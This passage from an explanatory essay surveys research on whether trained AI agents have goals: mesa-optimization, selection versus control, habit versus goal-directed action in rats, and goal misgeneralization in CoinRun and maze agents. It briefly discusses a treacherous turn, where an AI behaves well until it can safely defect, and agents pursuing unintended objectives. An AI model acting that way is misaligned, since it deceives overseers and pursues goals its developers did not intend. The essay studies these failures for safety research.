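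The story answers Barnett's point about humans fairly well. People needn't search all the time to count as searchers in the way that matters for safety. But the story has little bearing on the lander, which never searches. Carol is the closer parallel, and she may be trying to leave when she walks through the open door.

Rohin Shah, whose tic-tac-toe comparison had appeared the year before Barnett's first essay, took Barnett's side. Shah located the risk in systems whose capabilities carry over to new situations while their objectives do not, and defined a system's objective by the intentional stance, so that it is whatever goal best explains and predicts what the system does. Bob counts on this definition and so does the lander. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 paper's sense, and worried that people who read the paper would look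 only for agents with an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function. (Shah also pointed out that Barnett wrote the first essay right after the two of them had talked, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence.)

If objectives are defined this way, an observer has to decide what would count as a mistake before inferring a goal from behavior, and behavior alone doesn't determine that. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) helps to show the problem by distinguishing two ways a trained agent can go wrong in an unfamiliar situation: it may become incompetent, or it may stay competent and pursue something else. A lander that sets down gently in the red crater has kept its skills, while one that hits a ridge on the way there seems to have lost them. But an observer who assumes that every agent does exactly what it aims to do would conclude that the second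 lander was aiming for the ridge.

In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik tried to keep what was useful in the 2019 paper without its definition of a mesa-optimizer. Mikulik separated two claims that the paper had combined. The first, which Mikulik was happy to drop, is that trained agents are well described as optimizers. The second is that, however they are best described, their own goals will in general differ from the reward used in training. The second claim needs only a distinction between what a system pursues and what someone selected it for, and Mikulik found it hard to imagine any account of goals that didn't allow that distinction.

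Barnett proposed falling back on the intentional stance for the rest. Mikulik agreed that this would be easy but thought goals involve more than interpretation, since neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain and people experience their own goals directly. On this view, "trying" doesn't require search, though it may require some particular kind of mechanism.

### Selection and control

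Soon after the 2019 paper appeared, Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimizer" for two quite different things. The first is a selection process, which can try any option, get a score for each, and discard all but the best. Training a neural network is an example. The algorithm may pass through millions of bad settings of the weights, which doesn't matter as long as the last one is good.

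A heat-seeking missile is Demski's example of a control process. It has sensors and steers with fins or thrusters. It flies only one path, so it can't test a path, score the result and try another. Each correction changes where it will be when it makes the next one. We can still judge how impressive the hit was, but only by comparing the missile's path with others it might have taken but never generated.

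The missile shows how much a controller can do without searching. Many real ones use a rule known as proportional navigation. If $\lambda$ is the direction from the missile to the target and $\gamma$ is the direction in which the missile is flying, the rule is

$$\dot\gamma = N\,\dot\lambda$$

The dots stand for rates of change, and $N$ is a constant that is usually between 3 and 5. If the target drifts right across the missile's view at 2 degrees per second and $N$ is 4, the missile turns right at 8 degrees per second. When the target stops drifting while the distance shrinks, the two are on course to collide. This calculation uses no list of candidate paths.

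Demski arranges other examples by how much like agents they seem. A bottle cap has no sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses the temperature and turns the heating up or down. Actual thermostats store the temperature they are set to, but a more complicated controller, with many sensors and many ways to act, might have no single place that represents the target. Demski thinks plants are like this. A guided missile might use a simple model of the world to track its target, but if it steers by formula, it still has no goal by the 2019 definition. A chess program is also a controller, because each move in a real game counts, but it contains a selection process that tries out thousands of moves, so it is the first of these examples to meet the definition. Demski thinks that things become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program.

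The bottle cap was one reason for requiring search, but Demski's examples suggest that other criteria could exclude it. The cap also doesn't sense or correct anything, so a measure of how well a system steers could give bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a much higher one. Barnett's lander would score well too, because it corrects its horizontal position toward red ground, roughly as a thermostat corrects temperature toward a set point.

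The distinction between selection and control may not sort objects as neatly as this suggests. Demski considered the possibility that they are two ways of analyzing the same thing, and Mikulik preferred that reading. For example, a chess program can be described as selecting among moves if we look at its internal workings, or as controlling the course of the game if we look at its play from outside. Mikulik thought these two views loosely matched the 2019 paper's distinction between the objective a system uses internally and the one its behavior appears to serve.

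Whether a controller runs an explicit search still matters for safety. Demski expects that a powerful controller without search could be badly misaligned, but that it wouldn't use explicit planning to carry out a treacherous turn, a strategy of behaving well until it is safe to stop. According to one comment in Demski's exchange with Mikulik, made with low confidence, a learned controller is more likely than a searching agent to stop pursuing anything coherent in unfamiliar conditions.

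### Whether training favors search

If training nearly always produced networks that search, a definition of trying that excluded the lander would leave out few networks. Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect training to favor search, both of which depend on how varied the task is. They expected no such tendency for tic-tac-toe, because simple rules are enough.

Their first reason concerns where it pays to do the work of finding good actions. They measure this work in bits, where one bit cuts the set of remaining possibilities in half. Suppose that the environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. Finding a network that can do $x$ bits of its own searching uses up $f(x)$ of them, and training has to divide the rest among all $N$ situations. The network can put its whole $x$ bits into the situation it is facing.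 The best amount of internal search is then

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If $P=1{,}000$ and, purely for illustration, $f(x)=x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$, as long as $f(x)$ does not exceed $P$. With two situations, the network should do 1 bit of searching, and training adds 499.5 bits for each. With 60 situations, the network should do 30 bits, and training adds fewer than 2 for each. The more varied the world, the more it helps to leave decisions until the situation is known. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications.

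The other reason is compression. They argue that training tends to favor simple networks, and that a search procedure can be a very short way to write down a complicated policy. For example, a route through a maze with 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, to list turn by turn. A program that solves any maze can be shorter than that. If training strongly favors short programs, it might produce the general maze-solver even though it only ever used one maze.

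*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) challenges the compression argument by pointing out that a program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list repeatedly until it happens to be in order, is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, instead adjusts a computation of fixed size to improve its performance. That computation might have 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications in each and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation used to generate and score candidates is unavailable for a better policy, so a "diffuse bundle of heuristics" may perform better than search.

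The toy model has the same gap. It counts the effort training needs to find a search procedure but not the computation needed to run it, apart from a footnote saying that a network's limited computing power will put some ceiling on $x$. Hubinger and colleagues did expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers, and they conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be one. They also noted that developers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favors heuristics. So the two sides disagree mainly about how strongly gradient descent is biased toward functions with short descriptions. In an unresolved exchange in the comments on the 2022 essay, one reader argued that simple behaviors correspond to more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to find them. The reply was that training finds functions that are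 small in a certain mathematical sense, which isn't the same as being short to describe.

The compute argument also does not rule out search. It is weakest for tasks with few regularities, such as solving randomly generated mazes, where there may be no better method than search. It is also compatible with controllers that have recognizable goals, including a network that compares the current state with a desired one and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does.

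John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to what the essay meant by search. Wentworth wrote that listing actions and evaluating their consequences is just brute force, and that search in general is any method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. People working on a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and directly evaluate few complete solutions. The reply in defense of the essay was that this definition was too broad to be useful, since it would include equation-solving methods that compute the answer directly and never consider a wrong one.

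Under Wentworth's definition, an efficient network could search without listing many candidates, which would make the compute argument much weaker. The lander still wouldn't qualify, because it handles only one problem and nobody can give it another without rewriting its rules.

### The best program for a slow machine

There is an older way to think about limited computation, which doesn't depend on what gradient descent prefers. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask which program a given machine should run. An agent that always takes the best possible action is usually impossible to build, because working out the best action takes too long. They therefore apply the standard of optimality to the program and not to each action. In slightly simplified notation, a program is bounded optimal if it is

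$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,E,U)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that can run on machine $M$, and $V$ measures how well a program does, according to the utility function $U$, when it runs on $M$ in environment $E$. Time passes in the environment while the program computes. One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine that has limited time to determine where each letter should go.

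Suppose a lander has to choose one of four engine settings 50 times a second, and its computer can simulate 1,000 moments of flight before each choice. Checking every sequence of choices four steps ahead takes $4+16+64+256=340$ simulated moments, and five steps takes 1,364, which is too many. An exhaustive search can therefore look only four steps, or 0.08 seconds, ahead. A cleverer search would reach further, but on a slow enough machine, a few well-chosen steering rules will land the craft more often than any search. The bounded-optimal program for that machine then contains no search.

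Under a definition that requires search, a machine running a program that searches 0.08 seconds ahead and flies into a ridge may be trying to land. Oddly, the same machine isn't trying to do anything when it runs the program best suited to landing, because that program doesn't search. On a faster computer, the best program could again be one that searches, although the task and the standard of success would be the same.

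Someone who thinks trying requires search can fairly reply that trying is different from succeeding, since a clumsy person may try harder than a skilled one. Bounded optimality also proves less about goals than it seems to, because $U$ belongs to whoever is judging the program and needn't appear inside it. The tic-tac-toe table could be bounded optimal on a machine with 10 kilobytes of memory and time to read one entry per move, yet the table wasn't trying to win. The lander has a better claim to having a goal because it corrects for gusts of wind that nobody listed in advance, and because changing one color in its rules changes where it goes. This evidence suggests that a policy can have something like an aim without search, although the lander will fly to red ground even if nothing there is worth reaching anymore.

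## Rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested whether rats, like the red-seeking lander, keep working for an outcome after it has become worthless. The answer depends partly on how much practice a rat has had.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whatever they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. When the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with an aversion to its food pressed less than the control rats.

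The control rats had also learned to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite would have reduced pressing in both groups. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No food arrived during the test, a condition psychologists call extinction, so the rats couldn't discover at the lever that pressing now produced food they disliked. They had learned that pressing brought this food while they still liked it, and had learned to dislike it on other occasions, so they had to combine the two pieces of knowledge.

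Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman had earlier disagreed about what animals learn from reward. Thorndike thought a reward strengthens the link between a situation, such as the sight of a lever, and a response, such as pressing it, without becoming part of what the animal learns. Tolman thought the animal learns what its action leads to. On Thorndike's theory, the illness should not affect how much the rats press, because it was not associated with the lever or with pressing. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less after the illness, as Tolman would have expected.

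*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) compares moderate training, such as four daily sessions, with extensive training over about 15. Moderately trained rats press much less once the food has lost its value, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, as Thorndike would have expected.

Experiments on brain damage suggest that different circuits control pressing that depends on the food's value and pressing that doesn't. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally, but even after long training they stop pressing when the food loses its value. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, keep pressing even after only moderate training. Two rats can therefore press the same lever at about the same rate for different internal reasons, and only the devaluation test reveals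 the difference.

### Goal-directed actions and habits

Contingency degradation is a companion test that changes what the action does but leaves the food as desirable as before. Suppose that pressing the lever in any given second produces a pellet with probability 0.05 and that not pressing produces nothing. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with probability 0.05 in the seconds without a press as well, so the rat can get just as many by sitting still. A rat that presses because pressing brings food should slow down, while a rat with a strong habit carries on. The results are slightly harder to interpret than those of devaluation in extinction, because food keeps arriving and the rat can gradually adjust to the new arrangement without representing what a press does.

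Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it responds to both kinds of change, and habitual if it responds to neither. The names fit because the tests target the two parts of an ordinary explanation of action. Drummond and Niv say that a rat acts purposefully if it presses the lever because it knows that this will produce a pellet and because it wants the pellet. Devaluation stops the rat wanting the pellet, and degradation makes its knowledge out of date. Drummond and Niv also give the example of people who have moved house, who can plan a new route home but may take the old turning out of habit while talking to a friend.

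The labels "habit" and "goal-directed" apply to particular actions at particular times, not to whole animals. Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. They then fed the rats until the animals were full and tested them without food rewards. The rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less often. By the psychologists' definition, pressing was a habit and pulling was goal-directed, although they were consecutive steps toward the same food.

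### A stored value and a plan

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that goal-directed action is model-based reinforcement learning and habit is model-free. In their theory the brain contains a controller of each type, and both estimate the same quantity. This is $Q(s,a)$, the probability of eventually getting a valued reward if the animal takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

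$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. When a trial ends, $Q$ is the worth of the outcome. The model-based controller works through this formula each time it chooses, while the model-free one looks up stored results, as the model-free robot in the corridor did. Daw and colleagues call this caching. A cached number contains no information about the kind of food it came from, so learning that pellets cause illness can't change it.

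For example, suppose a rat can press a lever, which reliably produces a pellet worth 1.0, or do something else worth 0.6. Illness then makes the pellets worthless. A planner works out that a press leads to a pellet and that a pellet is now worth 0, so it switches to the alternative without pressing even once. A model-free learner starts with a stored value of 1.0 for pressing, and this changes only as a result of further presses. After each one, the learning algorithm compares the stored value with the reward $r$ and closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap:

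$$Q \leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 and $r=0$, each worthless pellet the rat eats reduces the stored value by a tenth. The value falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and then 0.590, so the rat switches after five pellets.

It takes longer if the rat has to press the lever and then go to a food tray, as in many of these experiments. The stored value of pressing moves toward the stored value of going to the tray, which has to fall first. If both start at 1.0, the stored value of pressing is $0.9^n(1+n/9)$ after $n$ rounds, and it first drops below 0.6 in the fourteenth round.

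In an extinction test, pressing the lever delivers no pellets. Each unrewarded press lowers the stored value of pressing, but it does so just as fast in control rats, which still like the food. A purely model-free rat would therefore press as often as a control rat, and overtrained rats come close to this.

Daw and colleagues explain the effect of overtraining by supposing that the brain uses the controller whose estimates are more certain. Planning works well with little experience, but its errors build up with each step it looks ahead. Cached values are easy to look up but take a lot of experience to learn. In simulations with one lever and one food, planning controlled the lever press early in training and caching took over later. Planning kept control of going to the food tray, because that action is only one step from the food. When the simulated animal had two actions that produced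 different foods, its experience was divided between them, and planning kept control of the lever press too. Real rats show the same pattern, although Daw and colleagues say the evidence about the food tray is less persuasive than the rest.

They also reject the idea that habit is irrational. Both controllers, they write, are pursuing "identical rational ends", and caching is sometimes the more effective way to get food. On these grounds, one could say that a rat pressing out of habit is still trying to get food, since the stored value of pressing is high only because pressing used to bring food. But the rat keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food, so "it is trying to get food" predicts its behavior only while the food is worth having.

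### Passing the test without search

An amortized policy whose weights stay fixed after training can still respond when an outcome loses its value, provided it takes the current value of outcomes as an input. If it relies instead on a value stored in its weights, it will keep pressing however many worthless pellets it gets, whereas a model-free rat can eventually learn to stop.

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, point out that an outcome's worth depends on the animal's motivation, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A network could control two levers, one for each of two foods, and receive two numbers, $u_A$ and $u_B$, for what the foods are currently worth. If these numbers vary during training, the network can learn to press the lever for A when $u_A>u_B$ and the lever for B otherwise. A single layer can compute this. When food A becomes worthless, $u_A$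 drops to 0 and the next forward pass selects B, even though the weights haven't changed and the network hasn't simulated any consequences.

The tic-tac-toe table could handle the reversed rule in the same way if its input included the rule. A table with one row for good pellets and another for bad ones would also pass the devaluation test, so passing means little if training already covered the change. The rats did something harder, since they had never pressed the lever when its food was bad. A fair test would give a network a combination of lever, food and value that was missing from its training.

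For some actions, devaluing the food changes a rat's behavior only if the rat has already experienced the food in its devalued state, for example by eating it when it wasn't hungry. Psychologists call this incentive learning. The standard explanation is that the goal-directed system must learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food reduces the uncertainty in the planner's estimate, which makes the planner more likely than before to control the action in place of the cache.

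A network can also infer what is worth having from the rewards it receives. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward in its internal activity from one step to the next. At each step the network received an observation, its previous action and the previous reward, and it output a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. A model-free algorithm adjusted the weights over a long series of small problems. In one set, the network chose repeatedly between two options whose reward probabilities differed from problem to problem.

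Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the task. The weights couldn't change, so it was learning through its activity. In another experiment, the network adjusted its choices faster when payoffs were changing often, as human subjects had. Its effective learning rate was thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 the model-free algorithm had used to adjust its weights. In most amortized policies, reward affects only training, but in this network reward was also an input to every later forward pass.

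Such networks can behave like planners on the two-step task, a standard experiment for telling model-based from model-free behavior in people. The subject chooses between two buttons. One usually leads to room X and occasionally to room Y, and the other does the reverse. One room gives a reward more often, and which one changes from time to time. Suppose the left button leads to X 80 percent of the time, and a subject presses left, ends up in Y, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to press left again, because that press was followed by a reward. A planner presses right, because Y now looks like the better room and the right button leads there more often.

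| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Same button | Same button |
| Usual room, no reward | Other button | Other button |
| Unusual room, reward | Same button | Other button |
| Unusual room, no reward | Other button | Same button |

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, reports testing this kind of network on a version of the task that gave planning a greater advantage. The network was trained with a model-free algorithm, but its choices followed the planner's pattern. When the researchers removed reward from its inputs, it performed no better than chance. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists planner-like behavior on the two-step task among the findings that the 2018 model also explains.

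This doesn't prove that the network plans. The planner's column in the table is a rule with four rows, and a network could follow it by remembering whether the last room was the usual one and whether there was a reward. For a similar reason, the 2016 paper calls the behavior model-based only in keeping with standard practice in neuroscience. Researchers have looked for planning more directly inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Still, even if the network only follows the four-row rule, its behavior shows that a network with fixed weights can change what it pursues when the rewards change. Unlike a rat in an extinction test, the network has to collect some of the new rewards first.

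### Habits without values

Some psychologists doubt that habits are model-free learning at all. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that an animal may form a habit just by repeating an action, whether or not the action pays. In simplified form, the strength $H$ of a habit changes like this:

$$H\leftarrow H+\alpha\,(c-H)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the animal has just taken the action in that situation and 0 if it has done something else. The formula looks like the one for stored values, but it contains no reward. If the rat presses five more times and eats a worthless pellet each time, a stored value of 1.0 drops to 0.59, whereas a habit strength of 0.9 rises to 0.94 because each press strengthens it. The habit weakens only if something else makes the rat act differently.

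Miller and colleagues simulate an agent that combines habits of this kind with a system that learns values. At first, action A is rewarded half the time and action B is never rewarded. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The value-learning system soon assigns B the higher value, but the habit stays biased toward A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. The model also reproduces the effects of overtraining, devaluation and contingency degradation.

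Miller and colleagues also cite evidence from the brain. Damage to different regions separates habits from goal-directed actions quite cleanly, but brain activity linked to model-free and model-based learning mostly overlaps, in regions associated with goal-directed action. They therefore classify both types of learning as goal-directed, because both depend on expected reward, and put habits in a separate, "value-free" category.

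If Miller and colleagues are right, a failed devaluation test doesn't reveal whether an agent was acting on an out-of-date value or on no value at all. The same distinction applies to networks. A DQN agent acts on estimates of future reward, so it resembles the model-free learner. A network that learns to copy an expert's moves is closer to Miller and colleagues' idea of a habit. In their model, the habit system learns from everything the animal does, including its goal-directed actions, so it gradually takes over frequent decisions. An amortized network trained on a planner's solutions takes over the planner's decisions in much the same way.

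A PPO network fits neither description well. It needn't contain any estimate of reward, but its training strengthened actions based on how well they turned out rather than how often it had taken them. It would therefore be misleading to call all amortized policies habits.

### Whether "goal-directed" means "model-based"

Adam Shimi came across the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual behavior in Sutton and Barto's textbook. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020), he asked whether Rohin Shah had been trying to draw the same distinction in comparing minimax with the lookup table. Minimax has a model of the game, and the table looks a lot like a set of habits. Shimi noticed that the match was imperfect, because habits adapt, though slowly, whereas some of Shah's examples of agents without goals, such as a robot that only twitches, aren't adapted to any environment.

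Shah agreed that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, since they use a model to search for a course of action that earns a high reward. But Shah thought that powerful model-free agents usually are too, and gave the examples of OpenAI Five, the *StarCraft II* program AlphaStar, and AlphaZero without its tree search. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It normally searches through possible continuations with the help of a neural network. With the search switched off, the network chooses a move in one forward pass, and it still seems to be playing to win.

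Calling this network model-free is slightly loose, because AlphaZero's training taught it to predict which moves a search would favor. It is still a good example of amortization, and it shows how two of the tests can give different results. If we assume the network is trying to win, we can predict a lot about its play in positions it has never encountered. But its input describes the position and not what counts as winning, so if delivering checkmate suddenly lost the game, the network would presumably keep doing it. Shah's examples are goal-directed if that means a goal helps predict their behavior in new situations, but not if it means they respond to a change in value.

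Shah also didn't think there was a sharp line between agents that are goal-directed and agents that aren't. An agent that solves mazes by always following the wall on its right has no model of the maze, but Shah thought it was somewhat goal-directed even if a programmer had written the rule. Shah agreed that a model-based agent would be less goal-directed if it never updated its model when the environment changed. Such an agent might run an elaborate search and still fail a devaluation test, because it would plan using the food's old value.

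### Agency and intent without planning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives model-free agents more credit than the psychologists' terms suggest. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that to be an agent in the most basic sense, a system must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process that was sensitive to how its outputs helped it do well over a whole series of interactions.

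AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, doesn't qualify because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so no label can be a means to anything later. A DQN agent that plays Atari games qualifies because its learning gives credit to moves that earn no points immediately but lead to situations where it can score. The agent doesn't have to be able to predict those situations when it moves. Butlin adds that it remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, since its outputs still result from that learning.

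On Butlin's view, whether a system is an agent depends partly on its history. Suppose engineers record a DQN agent's move in every situation and train another network to copy those moves by supervised learning. Butlin says the copy isn't an agent, even though it behaves identically, because nothing in its own training responded to the consequences of its moves. He accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent either. Ned Block, by contrast, thought that the origin of his conversation machine didn't affect whether it was intelligent.

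Knowing whether a network is the original or a perfect copy doesn't help predict what it will do next. The distinction may matter in practice, because a real copy learns from a limited set of recorded moves and could behave differently in situations those moves don't cover. Butlin asks instead when there is a standard by which an agent's own behavior succeeds or fails. He also warns that having a goal in his sense differs from being goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. A rat that presses a lever out of habit can have the goal of getting food even though its lever pressing is not goal-directed.

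In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He reserves a more demanding kind, which one may reasonably call acting for reasons, for systems that use a model to search forward. Other philosophers set the minimum higher. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A purely model-free learner has no such model, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

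Law raises a similar question about intent, which can determine whether a killing is murder and is part of the definition of offenses such as fraud. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can have intent without planning. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists disagree about whether the mind divides this way, but they think model-free agents resemble System 1 because these agents react to a situation without reflecting on it.

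Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't include planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward function can stand in for wanting, and that training can stand in for belief, because training makes an action more likely if it has tended to produce the rewarded outcome. They admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", since the agent can't predict what its action will do.

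Duff's other test avoids some of this difficulty. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if, when acting, the agent would consider the action a failure without it. Ashton and Franklin propose applying the test to agents that estimate future reward, because an outcome worse than the estimate is a simple form of disappointment. Wang and colleagues' network outputs such an estimate, but many deployed policies don't, because developers often need it only during training. A low estimate also doesn't show which missing outcome was disappointing, since it is a single number, like the rat's stored value for pressing.

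Human habits provide the best argument that intent doesn't require deliberation. A driver who stops at a red light without thinking still stops intentionally. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that habitual actions can be intentional. But Schlosser also requires that the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even long ago. The driver did so when learning to stop at red lights. An overtrained rat's lever pressing was at least goal-directed before it became a habit, when it still depended on the value of the food. The model-free robot in the corridor had no such earlier stage, so applying the argument from human habits to it requires a further reason.

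Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. Their approach would let a court ask, for example, whether a recommender system intended to change its users' preferences because changing them was a necessary means to keeping them engaged. It works less well when the training environment doesn't distinguish between several outcomes the agent might have been pursuing, as with the lunar lander, for which landing on a pad and landing on red ground always happened together in training.

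## Game agents that pursue the wrong object

When two outcomes always occur together in training, an experimenter can separate them afterwards and see which one the agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments of this kind with agents trained on simple video games.

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train a feedforward network for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so the agent couldn't rely on a few memorized routes. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally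 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so it is hard to tell whether the coin attracts it. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and their agent missed the coin less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the training and compared the agent with a crude program that only moves right, sometimes jumping. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and the program in 55.50 percent. The agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain a gap that small. The coin may attract the agent slightly, but it is clearly not what the agent is running toward.

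When 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. The network could evidently learn to chase coins, but the original levels did not reward that more than running right.

"Running right" is itself a guess, since the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. PPO also trains a second output, the critic, to estimate the reward still to come. This estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the agent kept moving into places with lower estimates. This is awkward for Ashton and Franklin's proposal to look for an agent's intent in outcomes that fall short of its estimate, because going through the wall is such an outcome and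 the agent did it every time it could.

The same researchers built the maze of keys and chests that Barnett had imagined before his lunar lander example. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

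### What the definition assumes about goals

Rohin Shah proposed the name "goal misgeneralization", which Langosco and colleagues adopted. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say it happens when, in a new setting, a model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well, without tuning.

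Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that must visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, it shared the world with a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When they replaced this bot with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed and lost points. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the first failure as goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent did nothing coherent.

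The capability requirement excludes some trivial cases, such as the tic-tac-toe table. In the reversed game, the table completes lines competently, but nobody can quickly tune it to win because each wrong entry has to be corrected separately.

Otherwise the definition assumes very little about what a goal is. Shah and colleagues based it on the intentional stance, and they say the model needs neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. They apply the definition to Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They prompted it with ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknown quantities, and in every example the model had to get two values from the user before answering. Given 6 + 2, where nothing is unknown, it responded "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before it answers, but one could equally say it was copying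 the format of the examples.

"Goal" in this sense therefore includes much of what psychologists call habit. The agent that follows the bot fails the change-in-value test quite badly, because it receives its past reward as an input and could have used it to detect the losses. Wang and colleagues' network did respond to such an input, but it had trained on problems that differed in which option was rewarded, whereas the agent had always been rewarded for following the bot during training.

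Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning. Their definition depends on whether pursuit of some reward explains the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does, an idea that other researchers have turned into scores. Langosco and colleagues also say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can run past a coin without searching internally, and finding out what its network represents requires examining the network itself.

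### Channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internals of another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. The network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process the picture while preserving information about where things are in it.

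When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the corner region and the mouse came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

They then looked about halfway through the network, where its activity consists of 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 numbers each. When they moved the cheese, a patch of activity moved with it in 11 of the channels. The clearest was channel 55, which has positive numbers where the cheese is and negative ones elsewhere.

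To test whether the activity that tracks the cheese also affects the mouse's moves, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze and replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in another. If these channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change the mouse's moves only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but also something else. The result was weaker in a test on all the squares of 30 mazes, where the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves was 1.26 percent when the cheese could be anywhere in the second maze and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place.

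Next they tried to steer the mouse. They picked a square, found the matching point on channel 55's grid, and set the number there to +5.5 on every forward pass. The channel's value is normally about 0.6 where the cheese is. They did not change the other 32,767 numbers at that layer. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went toward the chosen square.

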